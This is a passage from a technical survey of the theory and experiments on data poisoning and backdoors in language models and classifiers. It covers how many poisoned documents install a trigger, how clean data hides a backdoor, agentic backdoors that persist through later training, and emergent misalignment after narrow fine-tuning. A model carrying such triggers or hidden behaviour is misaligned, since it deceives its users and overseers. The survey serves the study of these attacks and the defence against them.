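- a term in ε from the interaction between the poison and the unfinished clean learning, which changes as T^(γ−β) and so fades;
- a term in ε² from the poison alone, which grows as T^(2γ).

If the third and fourth terms dominate, they are equal at a time proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that time both are of order ε^(2β/(β+γ)), the same fractional power as before. Halder and colleagues suggest that this case describes larger models and that the mismatch term dominates in smaller ones.

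This is hard to apply to their measurements because the fractional power appears only if the training time grows as ε shrinks, whereas the experiments compared different values of ε after the same amount of training. At a fixed training time T, the theory's formula is a linear term plus a quadratic one. When both terms are positive, the slope on logarithmic axes lies between 1 and 2, and equals 1.5 where the terms are equal, whatever β and γ are. The theory can therefore account for the exponents above 1 in larger models, but so can any other source of a linear term.

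The exponents that fall towards 0 in smaller models are harder to explain. Halder and colleagues derive an exponent of 0 for the moment when the mismatch term equals the quadratic term, since the damage at that moment does not depend on ε. But this moment comes later for smaller ε, so at a fixed T the exponent would again be at least 1. An exponent near 0 would be consistent with a fixed loss of quality, for example if the network uses the same capacity on gibberish regardless of how much there is, but the experiments do not test for this.

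The theory also requires the network to have enough nearly flat directions, in the sense that the share of directions with curvature below x must fall as a power x^h as x shrinks. Halder and colleagues tested this on a separate model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They estimated the curvatures by multiplying the curvature matrix by thousands of vectors. The estimated h was about 0.05 at curvatures 10⁻⁵ times the largest, and rose to about 0.3 at 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest, the lowest level they plotted.

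The paper checks for a power law by comparing two estimates of h that weight the flattest directions differently. Their ratio tends to 1 for a power law with h up to 1, and to 2 if flat directions disappear faster than any power. The ratio fell from 1.47 to between 1.01 and 1.06, which makes a sudden shortage of flat directions unlikely. However, it comes close to 1 only at the last point, which is slightly past the level where the estimated error reaches the paper's tolerance. At the last point within the tolerance, the ratio is still about 1.15.

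With h = 0.3 and the paper's default choices for the other quantities, β is 0.65 and γ is 0.5, so the predicted exponent is 1.13. For the law to hold as ε falls tenfold, the late stage of training would have to last 7.4 times as long. The prediction is specific enough to test, but no measurements support the default choices for how the clean error and the poison spread over the flat directions. The quadratic approximation has some support, since Halder and colleagues cite earlier work in which it predicted training loss over stretches of up to 10% of a run. They prove the barrier, the cutoff law and the two regression exponents, but present this whole argument as a plausible mechanism.

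### Scaling laws that include data quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one for language models, the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), adds a term that falls with the number of parameters N, a term that falls with the number of training tokens n, and a constant. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add the quality of the data. They define quality as one minus the corrupted share, so with b and c for the two exponents in the data term their law is

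L = A/N^α + B/(n^b·(1−ε)^c) + E.

Corruption increases the loss by B·n^(−b)·((1−ε)^(−c) − 1). For small ε, this is about c·ε·B·n^(−b), which is linear in ε.

Subramanyam and colleagues fitted the law to 63 training runs of a small language model and 63 of a translation model. Each set covered three dataset sizes and seven shares of corrupted samples, from 0% to 50%, with three runs per combination. To corrupt a sample, they replaced half its tokens with random ones for the language model and blanked out half its tokens for the translation model. The measured increases in loss lay close to the fitted curve at every dataset size. The fits gave c = 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation.

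They interpret values of c below 1 as evidence that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality. But the formula raises the amount of data to the power b, so the relevant number is c/b. If corrupted samples taught the model nothing and did no harm, the effective amount of data would be (1−ε)n, and c would equal b. In language modelling, b and c are both 0.40, so including a sample with half its tokens randomised had about the same effect as leaving it out. In translation, b is 0.25 and c/b is 0.69, so a blanked-out sample still helped somewhat.

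The fitted law for language modelling predicts the following increases in loss per token. The lowest corrupted share in the experiments was 10%, so the 1% column is an extrapolation.

| Training tokens | 1% corrupted | 10% corrupted | 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.0016 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Subramanyam and colleagues show that their quality measure can be extended to cover three earlier laws, which deal with densely clustered data, text diversity and synthetic text, and repeated data. All of these reduce quality to a single number, so they cannot distinguish random noise from poison that pushes the model in a consistent direction. The experiments also used only one model size for each task, so they do not test whether larger models respond differently to the same corruption.

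Part of the damage that Halder and colleagues measured probably comes from training on less clean data, since their poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens. The Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of this effect. For their model with 774 million parameters, trained on 16.5 billion tokens, losing 10% of the clean tokens would raise the loss by about 0.017 and perplexity by about 1.7%. That is more than 60 times the effect of exact copying in the gibberish example. Comparing each poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same number of clean tokens would separate the effect of losing clean data from the harm done by the poison.

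The two approaches also give opposite predictions for longer training on data with a fixed poisoned fraction. In the law of Subramanyam and colleagues, the damage shrinks toward zero as n^(−b), because more data makes up for the corruption. In the theory of Halder and colleagues, the damage must eventually increase, because the terms for the mismatch and for the poison alone grow with training time.

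## How can a trigger work when almost none of the data contains it?

Every poisoned example Halder and colleagues used contained a trigger, but they measured only the loss on clean text. A model's behaviour on text that contains the trigger can change completely while its loss on clean text stays almost the same. A theory of backdoors therefore needs separate predictions for clean and triggered inputs.

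### Separate bounds for clean and triggered inputs

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) starts with a classifier that estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The adversary picks each training sample with probability ε, adds a fixed shift (the trigger) to its input and sets its label to 0. The training data then follows the mixture P_ε, where Q is the distribution of these altered samples.

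The theory uses two risks, each an average loss. The clean risk measures how far the model's predictions on clean inputs are from the true probabilities. The triggered risk measures how far its predictions on triggered inputs are from 0, the answer the adversary wants. Wang and colleagues call a backdoor successful if, as the dataset grows, neither risk exceeds a constant multiple of the risk of a model trained on clean data.

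Let r be the learning error, the average gap between the model's predictions and the best possible predictions for the poisoned data. Let h measure how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. It is the probability that a clean input lies further from its class average than a quarter of the length of the shift, measured along the direction of the shift, in whichever class this is more likely. If the loss is the absolute error, then

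clean risk ≤ r/(1−ε) + h/(1−ε)

triggered risk ≤ r/ε + h/ε.

For other losses, the overlap terms are raised to a different power and multiplied by a constant. The theorem also assumes that clean inputs become rarer with distance from their class average and that the shift is large enough compared with the distance between the classes.

The terms in r follow from averaging. Triggered samples make up a share ε of the data, so if the average error over all the data is r, the average error on triggered samples is at most r/ε. It reaches that value only if every other prediction is perfect. With a learning error r of 0.001 and 1% poison, the term in r is 0.00101 for clean inputs and 0.1 for triggered ones.

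The terms in h remain even if the model learns the poisoned data perfectly. Let f(x) be the true probability of class 1 for a clean input x, and let s(x) be the conditional poison share, here the share of training samples at x that are poisoned. A perfect learner predicts (1−s(x))·f(x). This is too low by s(x)·f(x) on clean inputs and too high by (1−s(x))·f(x) on triggered ones. Wang and colleagues show in their proof that the average error on triggered inputs is (1−ε)/ε times the average error on clean ones. With 1% poison, overlap therefore causes 99 times as much average error on triggered inputs as on clean ones.

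### Why both behaviours can coexist

If clean and triggered inputs never overlap, s(x) is 0 for every clean input and 1 for every triggered one. A perfect learner then gives the right answer to clean inputs and the adversary's answer to triggered ones, and the two behaviours do not compete. If the inputs do overlap, Wang and colleagues prove that both risks stay above a fixed level, however much training data there is.

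*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) supports this account for linear classifiers. It proves that as triggered inputs move further from clean ones, the poisoned classifier's weights approach those of the clean one, while the loss on the poisoned examples falls to zero. A very small change in the weights is then enough to produce the unwanted behaviour.

The model must also be able to represent both behaviours. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian, distant poison ruined the fit to clean data because one bell curve could not represent two groups. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this requirement precise for classifiers by defining memorisation capacity. This is roughly the number of groups of inputs, absent from clean data, that a model can label arbitrarily while still labelling clean data correctly. The paper proves that no backdoor is possible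 if this capacity is zero. Large neural networks have plenty of spare capacity.

### The theorem for generative models

For generative models, Wang and colleagues replace the probability of a class with the distribution of outputs given an input, such as the images that belong to a caption. Suppose all clean inputs have the same value in some direction, and the trigger moves inputs along that direction. No clean input can then equal a triggered one, so at every clean input the best prediction for the poisoned data is exactly the clean distribution, and the terms in h vanish. The risks are at most r/(1−ε) and r/ε, and if ε stays fixed, both shrink as fast as the learning error.

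Wang and colleagues tested this on two small models. The first was a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits from a class label. They added an eleventh label, whose training images were sevens with a small square in the corner. The model generated such sevens for the new label and ordinary digits for the other ten, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. The second was a translation model, trained on data that paired a particular word in the input with a fixed word in the translation. The fixed word appeared in over 96% of translations of sentences containing the trigger word, while a standard translation quality score fell by 0.3%.

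Both results fit the theorem but are weak tests of it. Learning an eleventh label is much like learning any of the other ten, and neither experiment varied the poisoned fraction or the amount of data.

A separate experiment with an image classifier did vary the poisoned fraction. The classifier gave the adversary's label to 41% of triggered images when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, 92% when 1% was and 98% when 5% was. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98% or more until poison made up over half the data, and fell to 42% when it made up 99%. This agrees with the factors 1/ε and 1/(1−ε) in the bounds. But the dataset size was fixed, so the fraction and number of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment cannot show which matters.

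### A constant trigger, equal learning rates and a fixed fraction

The theory assumes that the trigger adds the same shift to every input. A phrase that appears at different places in different documents does not add a constant shift to the text, although the theory's input can also be a network's internal representation of the text. The assumption matters little when clean and triggered inputs never overlap, because the proof for generative models then uses only that lack of overlap.

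Another assumption is that the learning error shrinks at the same rate on poisoned data as on clean data. Wang and colleagues argue that this nearly always holds, because adding poison seldom changes the general kind of function the model has to learn. This is plausible when the poisoned share of the data, ε, is fixed. When poison is very rare, however, the learning error is a poor measure of whether the model has learned the backdoor, because ignoring the trigger raises the error by at most ε.

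The main results also assume that ε stays fixed as the dataset grows, so the poison count must grow in proportion. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can succeed when ε shrinks towards zero. They suspect the answer depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm, and mention k-nearest neighbours. This algorithm predicts the average label of the k training inputs closest to a new one. If triggered inputs lie far from all clean ones, the k nearest neighbours of a triggered input are all poisoned once the poison count m reaches k, however much clean data there is. Developers usually increase k as the dataset grows to reduce error, and the required poison count then grows with k.

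### The same 250 documents at every model size

The largest experiment on this question found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained every combination with three random seeds.

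The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It counted as successful if the perplexity of the generated text rose by more than 50 when a prompt contained the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the backdoor failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion parameters and 0.0035%, about 22 times as much, for the model with 600 million. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all models, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

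Souly and colleagues then studied a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied how often a batch (the group of samples processed in one training step) contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, although the model needed more of them when they were packed more densely into batches.

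In a further test, the team added poison at three points in the original training run, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. With the learning rate held equal, the backdoor was strong after four fully poisoned batches in all three cases. Training on four times as much clean data beforehand made no visible difference.

Further training on clean data after the poisoning slowly lowered the attack's success rate. The rate started close to 100% for every mixture of poison, but fell at different speeds over at least 1,700 steps. Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about why the speeds differed. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked better. When they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the success rate fell to nearly zero in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 such examples reduced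 it to below 30%.

### The count also dominates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so experiments can cover a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. As they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes, which also ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

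Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. In the formulas for fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned samples grows roughly as log log n, so increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises it by only three to five. The formula for resumed pretraining does not include dataset size. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for a more complex behaviour, an unwanted action by a model that uses software tools. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned. The runs showed no steady trend when grouped by poisoned fraction. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this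 is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' study.

The clean examples instead kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that clean examples can teach a model which feature the unwanted behaviour is tied to. Adding clean data may therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without making it weaker.

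### What the bound predicts for a fixed count

The bound on triggered risk contains 1/ε, which seems to conflict with a constant count. How serious the conflict is depends on how fast the model learns. Wang and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows directly from their bound. Suppose the learning error falls as n^(−γ) and there is no overlap. Since ε = m/n, the bound on triggered risk is proportional to

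n^(−γ)/ε = n^(1−γ)/m.

If γ is below 1, the bound grows with the dataset unless the poison count m grows at least as fast as n^(1−γ). A constant m keeps the bound from growing only when γ reaches 1. If the learning error is c/n, the triggered risk is at most c/m, which is small when m is much larger than c. This still doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition of success, because with m fixed, the triggered risk may not shrink with the clean risk.

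The table shows how much the count would have to grow to keep the bound the same if the dataset grew 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

| γ | Example | Growth in the poison count |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Methods that assume only a smooth relationship, with 10 input dimensions | 23-fold |
| 0.40 | Language-model loss in the fit by Subramanyam and colleagues | 10-fold |
| 1/2 | Methods that assume only a smooth relationship, with 2 input dimensions | 6.6-fold |
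| 1 | Models with a fixed number of parameters, under squared error | None |

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough across this whole range, so the required count could have grown by a factor of at most 2.5, which corresponds to n^0.24. This rules out a fixed fraction of the data and the tenfold growth for γ = 0.40, but it does not show that the count is exactly constant.

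The experiments are consistent with the theorem, because an upper bound gives only a sufficient condition. The bound allows for all of the model's learning error to fall on triggered inputs. In a language model, most of the error probably comes from ordinary text, which is hard to predict, while the rule "gibberish follows this phrase" is easy to learn.

A theory that uses only the overall learning error cannot close this gap. Ignoring the trigger adds at most m/n to a model's learning error. When m is constant and γ is below 1, m/n is much smaller than n^(−γ) in a large dataset, so a model that has learned the backdoor can have practically the same learning error as one that has not.

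### Theories that predict a count

Manoj and Blum avoid the problem by considering classifiers that fit every training sample correctly, including every poisoned one. The poisoned samples then act as a complete training set for the backdoor, and the amount of clean data does not matter. To keep the error on triggered inputs below t with probability 1−δ, a count of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/t

is enough, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way. The result assumes that some model of the given kind can fit both the clean and the poisoned data.

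For a linear classifier with 100 inputs, d is 101, so an error of 1% requires on the order of 10,000 poisoned samples. The guarantee is far too cautious for large networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so the formula requires more poisoned samples for larger models, but the experiments found no such increase. Still, the guarantee shows that the number of poisoned samples can be the natural measure of poison when a model fits rare samples as well as common ones.

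*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) applies a similar argument to defense. It proves that installing a backdoor by efficient poisoning is a case of learning a rule from labelled examples. A defender can therefore learn the same rule from on the order of d/t labelled examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, address the question that Wang and colleagues left open. They note that with one poisoned sample the factor 1/ε equals n, which makes the earlier bound useless. They prove that a single sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and a common type of neural network, and that it changes the clean risk by an amount of order 1/n. Their proofs cover numerical inputs rather than text, and they do not study whether a defender's filter would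 catch the sample. The result shows that no general law requires a minimum fraction of poisoned data, but it does not explain why a language model needs more than 100 poisoned documents.

### Why clean data may fail to dilute the poison

The conditional poison share is part of the explanation because it stays at 100% when clean text never contains the trigger. Similarly, for each harmful request with a trigger, the fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues contained one without a trigger that the model refused. The poisoned share of harmful requests stayed at 50% while the team added up to 100,000 unrelated samples.

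A direct test would be to add the trigger to more and more clean documents and check whether the backdoor weakens as the conditional share falls, but Souly and colleagues did not do this. The conditional share also cannot explain why 100 poisoned documents fail to create a backdoor, since a faithful learner would reproduce the behaviour after one.

The number of training steps may explain the minimum number of poisoned samples. Each step moves the parameters only a little, so a model may need many steps on poisoned data before the trigger has a noticeable effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that densely packed poison works less well because the same number of samples then takes part in fewer steps. When they lowered the learning rate of GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, which is consistent with this explanation. They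 present the idea as a hypothesis and have not tested it separately.

A third possibility is that larger models learn from fewer examples. In the pretraining experiments, larger models usually had more clean data too, so their greater efficiency could have offset some of the dilution. Results from the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters provide a partial check. Each size was trained on three amounts of data spanning a fourfold range, and the backdoor worked about equally well throughout. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant over a hundredfold range of data at a single model size, so efficiency cannot be the whole explanation there.

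Separate evidence suggests that model size affects how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a fine-tuning backdoor became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Souly and colleagues could not have detected a difference this small, because they tested no counts between 100 and 250.

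Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose that so little poison can work because of feature learning, in which a network develops its own internal detectors during training. They solve a small classifier exactly, first as a purely linear model and then with one trainable feature, which the poison turns into a detector for the trigger. The trigger's success depends on the poisoned fraction ε times the square of the trigger's strength in the linear model, but times the fourth power with feature learning, so a much smaller fraction can be enough. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changes only at order ε². Models trained on synthetic data and three image datasets followed the predicted powers closely.

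Seddik and Seddik connect this result with the constant count in language models, but their theory does not derive that count. The theory assumes unlimited data, so n and m do not appear separately. For a trigger of given strength, success still depends on ε, so a larger clean dataset with the same number of poisoned samples would weaken the backdoor.

### Harder behaviours and forgetting

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured directly after pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder behaviour, an unwanted action that had to persist through three further stages of clean training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and counted a prompt as a success if the action occurred at least once in 32 attempts.

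With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely at every model size. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts. In the largest model, it succeeded on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 documents and on 20% with about 500,000. All the runs used a single random seed, and the small differences are probably noise. The required count therefore depends strongly on the behaviour and on later training. These results do not show whether the count is constant for a given hard behaviour, because too few of the smaller doses had any effect.

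Hu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. Averaged over three seeds, the success rate rose from 2% in the smallest model to 11% in the largest for one trigger, and from 13% to 93% for another. Results varied widely between seeds, with the middle-sized model's success rate on the second trigger ranging from 24% to 84%. The trend supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison, or retain more of it.

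Other evidence suggests that dilution can matter. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens into which researchers had inserted passages, biographies and test questions. Models memorised a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the dataset. A password that occurs once is easier to extract from a model trained on the smaller dataset. Models could also forget inserted text that stopped appearing partway through training.

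Forgetting could reconcile these results with the constant count, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each poisoned step raises the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour by a, and each clean step removes a small fraction δ of the accumulated rise. If m poisoned steps are spread evenly over a run of T steps, the rise at the end is about

a·m·(1 − e^(−δT))/(δT).

When δT is small, this is approximately a·m, so only the number of poisoned steps matters. When δT is large, it is approximately (a/δ)·(m/T), so only the fraction of steps that are poisoned matters. The table shows the result for 250 poisoned steps that each add 0.02.

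| Share forgotten per clean step | Rise in log-odds, 10,000 steps | Rise in log-odds, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4.98 | 4.53 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.16 | 0.25 |

A run that is 20 times as long hardly weakens the backdoor if forgetting is slow, but almost removes it if forgetting is faster. A model might forget a rare phrase slowly because clean text seldom changes the parameters that respond to it, whereas the wording of a memorised passage overlaps with much other text. Real forgetting need not follow this formula. In one test by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. That is slower in the long run than the constant rate assumed here, and it would make the change from count to fraction more gradual.

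## When does a small change in the data cause a sudden change in behaviour?

In the backdoor experiments, 100 poisoned documents had no effect, but 250 were enough to install the backdoor. Other kinds of corruption also seem harmless up to a certain amount. Linear response theory cannot predict such thresholds, because it extrapolates from the slope at zero poison. Two mathematical arguments can predict them, one based on which parameters training can reach and the other on how a model divides limited capacity among its sources of data. Corrupted fine-tuning data can also change a model's general character, but the evidence for a threshold in that case comes only from experiments.

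### A minimum amount of poison for a given model

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, study how much poison it takes for training to end at a particular set of parameters θ*. The condition is the one from linear response theory, applied at θ* instead of near the clean model. The poison must cancel the clean gradient:

(1−ε)∇L_P(θ*) + ε∇L_Q(θ*) = 0.

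The poison's gradient is an average over the poisoned samples. If the size of each sample's gradient is bounded, a small fraction of poisoned samples cannot cancel a large clean gradient.

To get a number, take the component of each gradient along θ*. Let c be the clean component, ⟨θ*, ∇L_P(θ*)⟩, which is the rate at which clean loss rises as all the parameters grow in proportion. Suppose that c is positive and that no possible sample has a component below −a. The left-hand side then has a component of at least (1−ε)c − εa, which can reach zero only if

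ε/(1−ε) ≥ τ, where τ = c/a.

The threshold τ is a ratio of poisoned to clean samples. It holds for every poison distribution Q, however cleverly the poison is designed.

The value of a depends on the loss. In two-class logistic regression, a sample's margin t is positive if the model labels it correctly, and grows with the model's confidence in the right label. The sample's component along θ* is −t/(1+e^t), which is never below −0.278. It is close to zero for samples the model classifies correctly with high confidence, because their gradient is tiny, and for samples near the boundary, because their margin is tiny. For misclassified samples, the component is positive and has no upper limit. If θ* misclassifies every clean sample with a margin of −1, c is 0.73 and τ is 2.6, so 72% of the training data would have to be poison.

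Lu and colleagues prove that reaching τ is also sufficient for linear classifiers whose inputs can take any value. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a single sample's gradient can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Any fraction of poison is therefore enough if it lies far enough away, much as with the single Gaussian. A classifier also has no threshold when c is negative.

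To test the threshold, the team chose harmful parameters, computed τ for them and retrained classifiers on the strongest poison they could find. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Classifier and images | τ | Loss at 0.03 poisoned per clean sample | Loss at 0.1 | Loss at τ | Loss with the chosen parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
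| Three-layer network, digits | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

When the amount of poison was set to τ, the retrained models did almost as badly as the chosen parameters. In a separate test on digits with too little poison, the gradient never came close to zero, as the theory requires. On a small artificial dataset, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the amount of poison reached τ.

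The table shows no such jump. Logistic regression on digits had already lost 64 points at less than a tenth of τ. The threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and other parameters that are nearly as harmful can need far less poison. The match at τ is also partly empirical. For more than two classes, and for neural networks, the theory proves only a lower limit on the poison required, which is about a quarter of the values in the table for ten classes and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet. The table uses the larger two-class values because they predicted the results better.

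All of these experiments used classifiers. The lower limit should also apply to a language model, because its last layer is a linear classifier over possible next tokens, but the limit would be weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a = 7.8 instead of 0.278, which makes τ 28 times smaller for the same c. A backdoored model also behaves almost normally on clean text, which makes both the clean gradient at its parameters and τ close to zero. Reachability therefore hardly limits backdoor triggers, although it does limit poison that would ruin a model's performance everywhere.

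### When a source of data becomes worth learning

A model with limited capacity may learn nothing from a source of data until that source is common enough. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, derive this from an idealised model that can store M bits, chosen to minimise its average loss. Facts, such as people's birth dates, make up a share r of its training data, and the rest is web text. Each fact has a frequency p within the fact data.

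Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss by r·p. The loss on web text follows a scaling law, A/M^α plus a constant, so one more bit about web text lowers the average loss by (1−r)·αA/M^(α+1). This benefit shrinks as the model stores more web text, while the benefit of facts stays the same until the model has stored them all. The best strategy is to spend everything on web text until the two benefits are equal:

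r·p = (1−r)·αA/M^(α+1).

When r is small, the critical model size and the critical mixing ratio are therefore

M* ∝ (1/(r·p))^(1/(α+1)) and r* ∝ 1/(p·M^(α+1)).

In a small example, α, A and p are all 1, and the facts fill 5 units of capacity. Web text is then the better use of capacity until it fills √((1−r)/r) units. The table shows what a model with 10 units of capacity does.

| Share of facts in the data, r | Capacity at which facts become worth storing | Share of the facts stored |
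|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.1 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 7.0 | 60% |
| 4% | 4.9 | 100% |

The change here is steep but continuous, though it gets closer to a jump if the facts take up less capacity. If they took up only 0.1 units, then at r = 1% a model would go from storing none of them to storing all of them as its capacity grew by about 1%.

Gu and colleagues tested the theory by training models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, but steadily more as their share rose above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model still recalled almost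 nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

The frequency of one fact in the whole dataset is f = r·p, so the theory predicts a threshold frequency

f* ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

The loss measured on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The exponent observed in models trained on biographies of varying frequency was 1.152. This means a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare, rather than the predicted 19 times. Three families of published models also followed a power law when tested on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The exponent differed between families.

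For poison, the theory implies that how often each piece of information recurs matters more than the poison's total share of the data. Gu and colleagues found that discarding some of the biographies while keeping their total share constant raised recall from almost zero to as much as 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. By the same logic, a model might fail to learn a large collection of unrelated false claims but learn a single claim repeated across the same number of documents. Removing near-copies from the data should therefore work well against poison that repeats one claim. A trigger is an extreme case, since every poisoned document contains the same short rule. If p is 1 instead of 1/320,000, the critical share is 320,000 times lower.

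The theory is partly consistent with the near-constant count reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, the threshold count is proportional to M^(−α), which falls by only a little over half between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At a fixed model size, however, the theory predicts that the count grows in proportion to the dataset, and the fine-tuning experiments contradict this. The theorem also assumes that the two sources contain unrelated information, so it does not cover poison that contradicts clean text, such as the false documents about the mineral.

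### When bad examples change a model's general character

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The training data contains no examples of the broader behaviour, so a model that learned only what the data shows would not behave this way.

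Several teams have measured how the effect depends on the share of bad data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers and varied how many were wrong. Ouyang, T and Jin (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, 2025) did the same in four domains. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They tested the models on the standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Kaplan (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026) used harmful medical advice to train a model that can reason before it answers, and tested it with reasoning on and off.

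| Bad data | Model | Test | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | GPT-4o | Unrelated questions | Misalignment appears at 25% bad data | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Unrelated questions | Mild misalignment appears at 75% | Wang and colleagues |
| Finance, health or legal answers | GPT-4o | Unrelated questions | Noticeable only above 75% | Ouyang and colleagues |
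| Faulty code | GPT-4o | Unrelated questions | No effect at any share | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Standard questions | Below 0.4% misaligned answers, up to 90% bad data | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | 22% misaligned answers at 20% bad data, 25% at 90% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Medical advice | Qwen3.5-9B | Reasoning on | No change up to 75%, clear change at 90% | Kaplan |
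| Medical advice | Qwen3.5-9B | Reasoning off | Steady increase with the share of bad data | Kaplan |

The two studies of health advice give very different thresholds, even though both used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. The results of Ouyang and colleagues are hard to interpret because their paper describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and reports a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in another.

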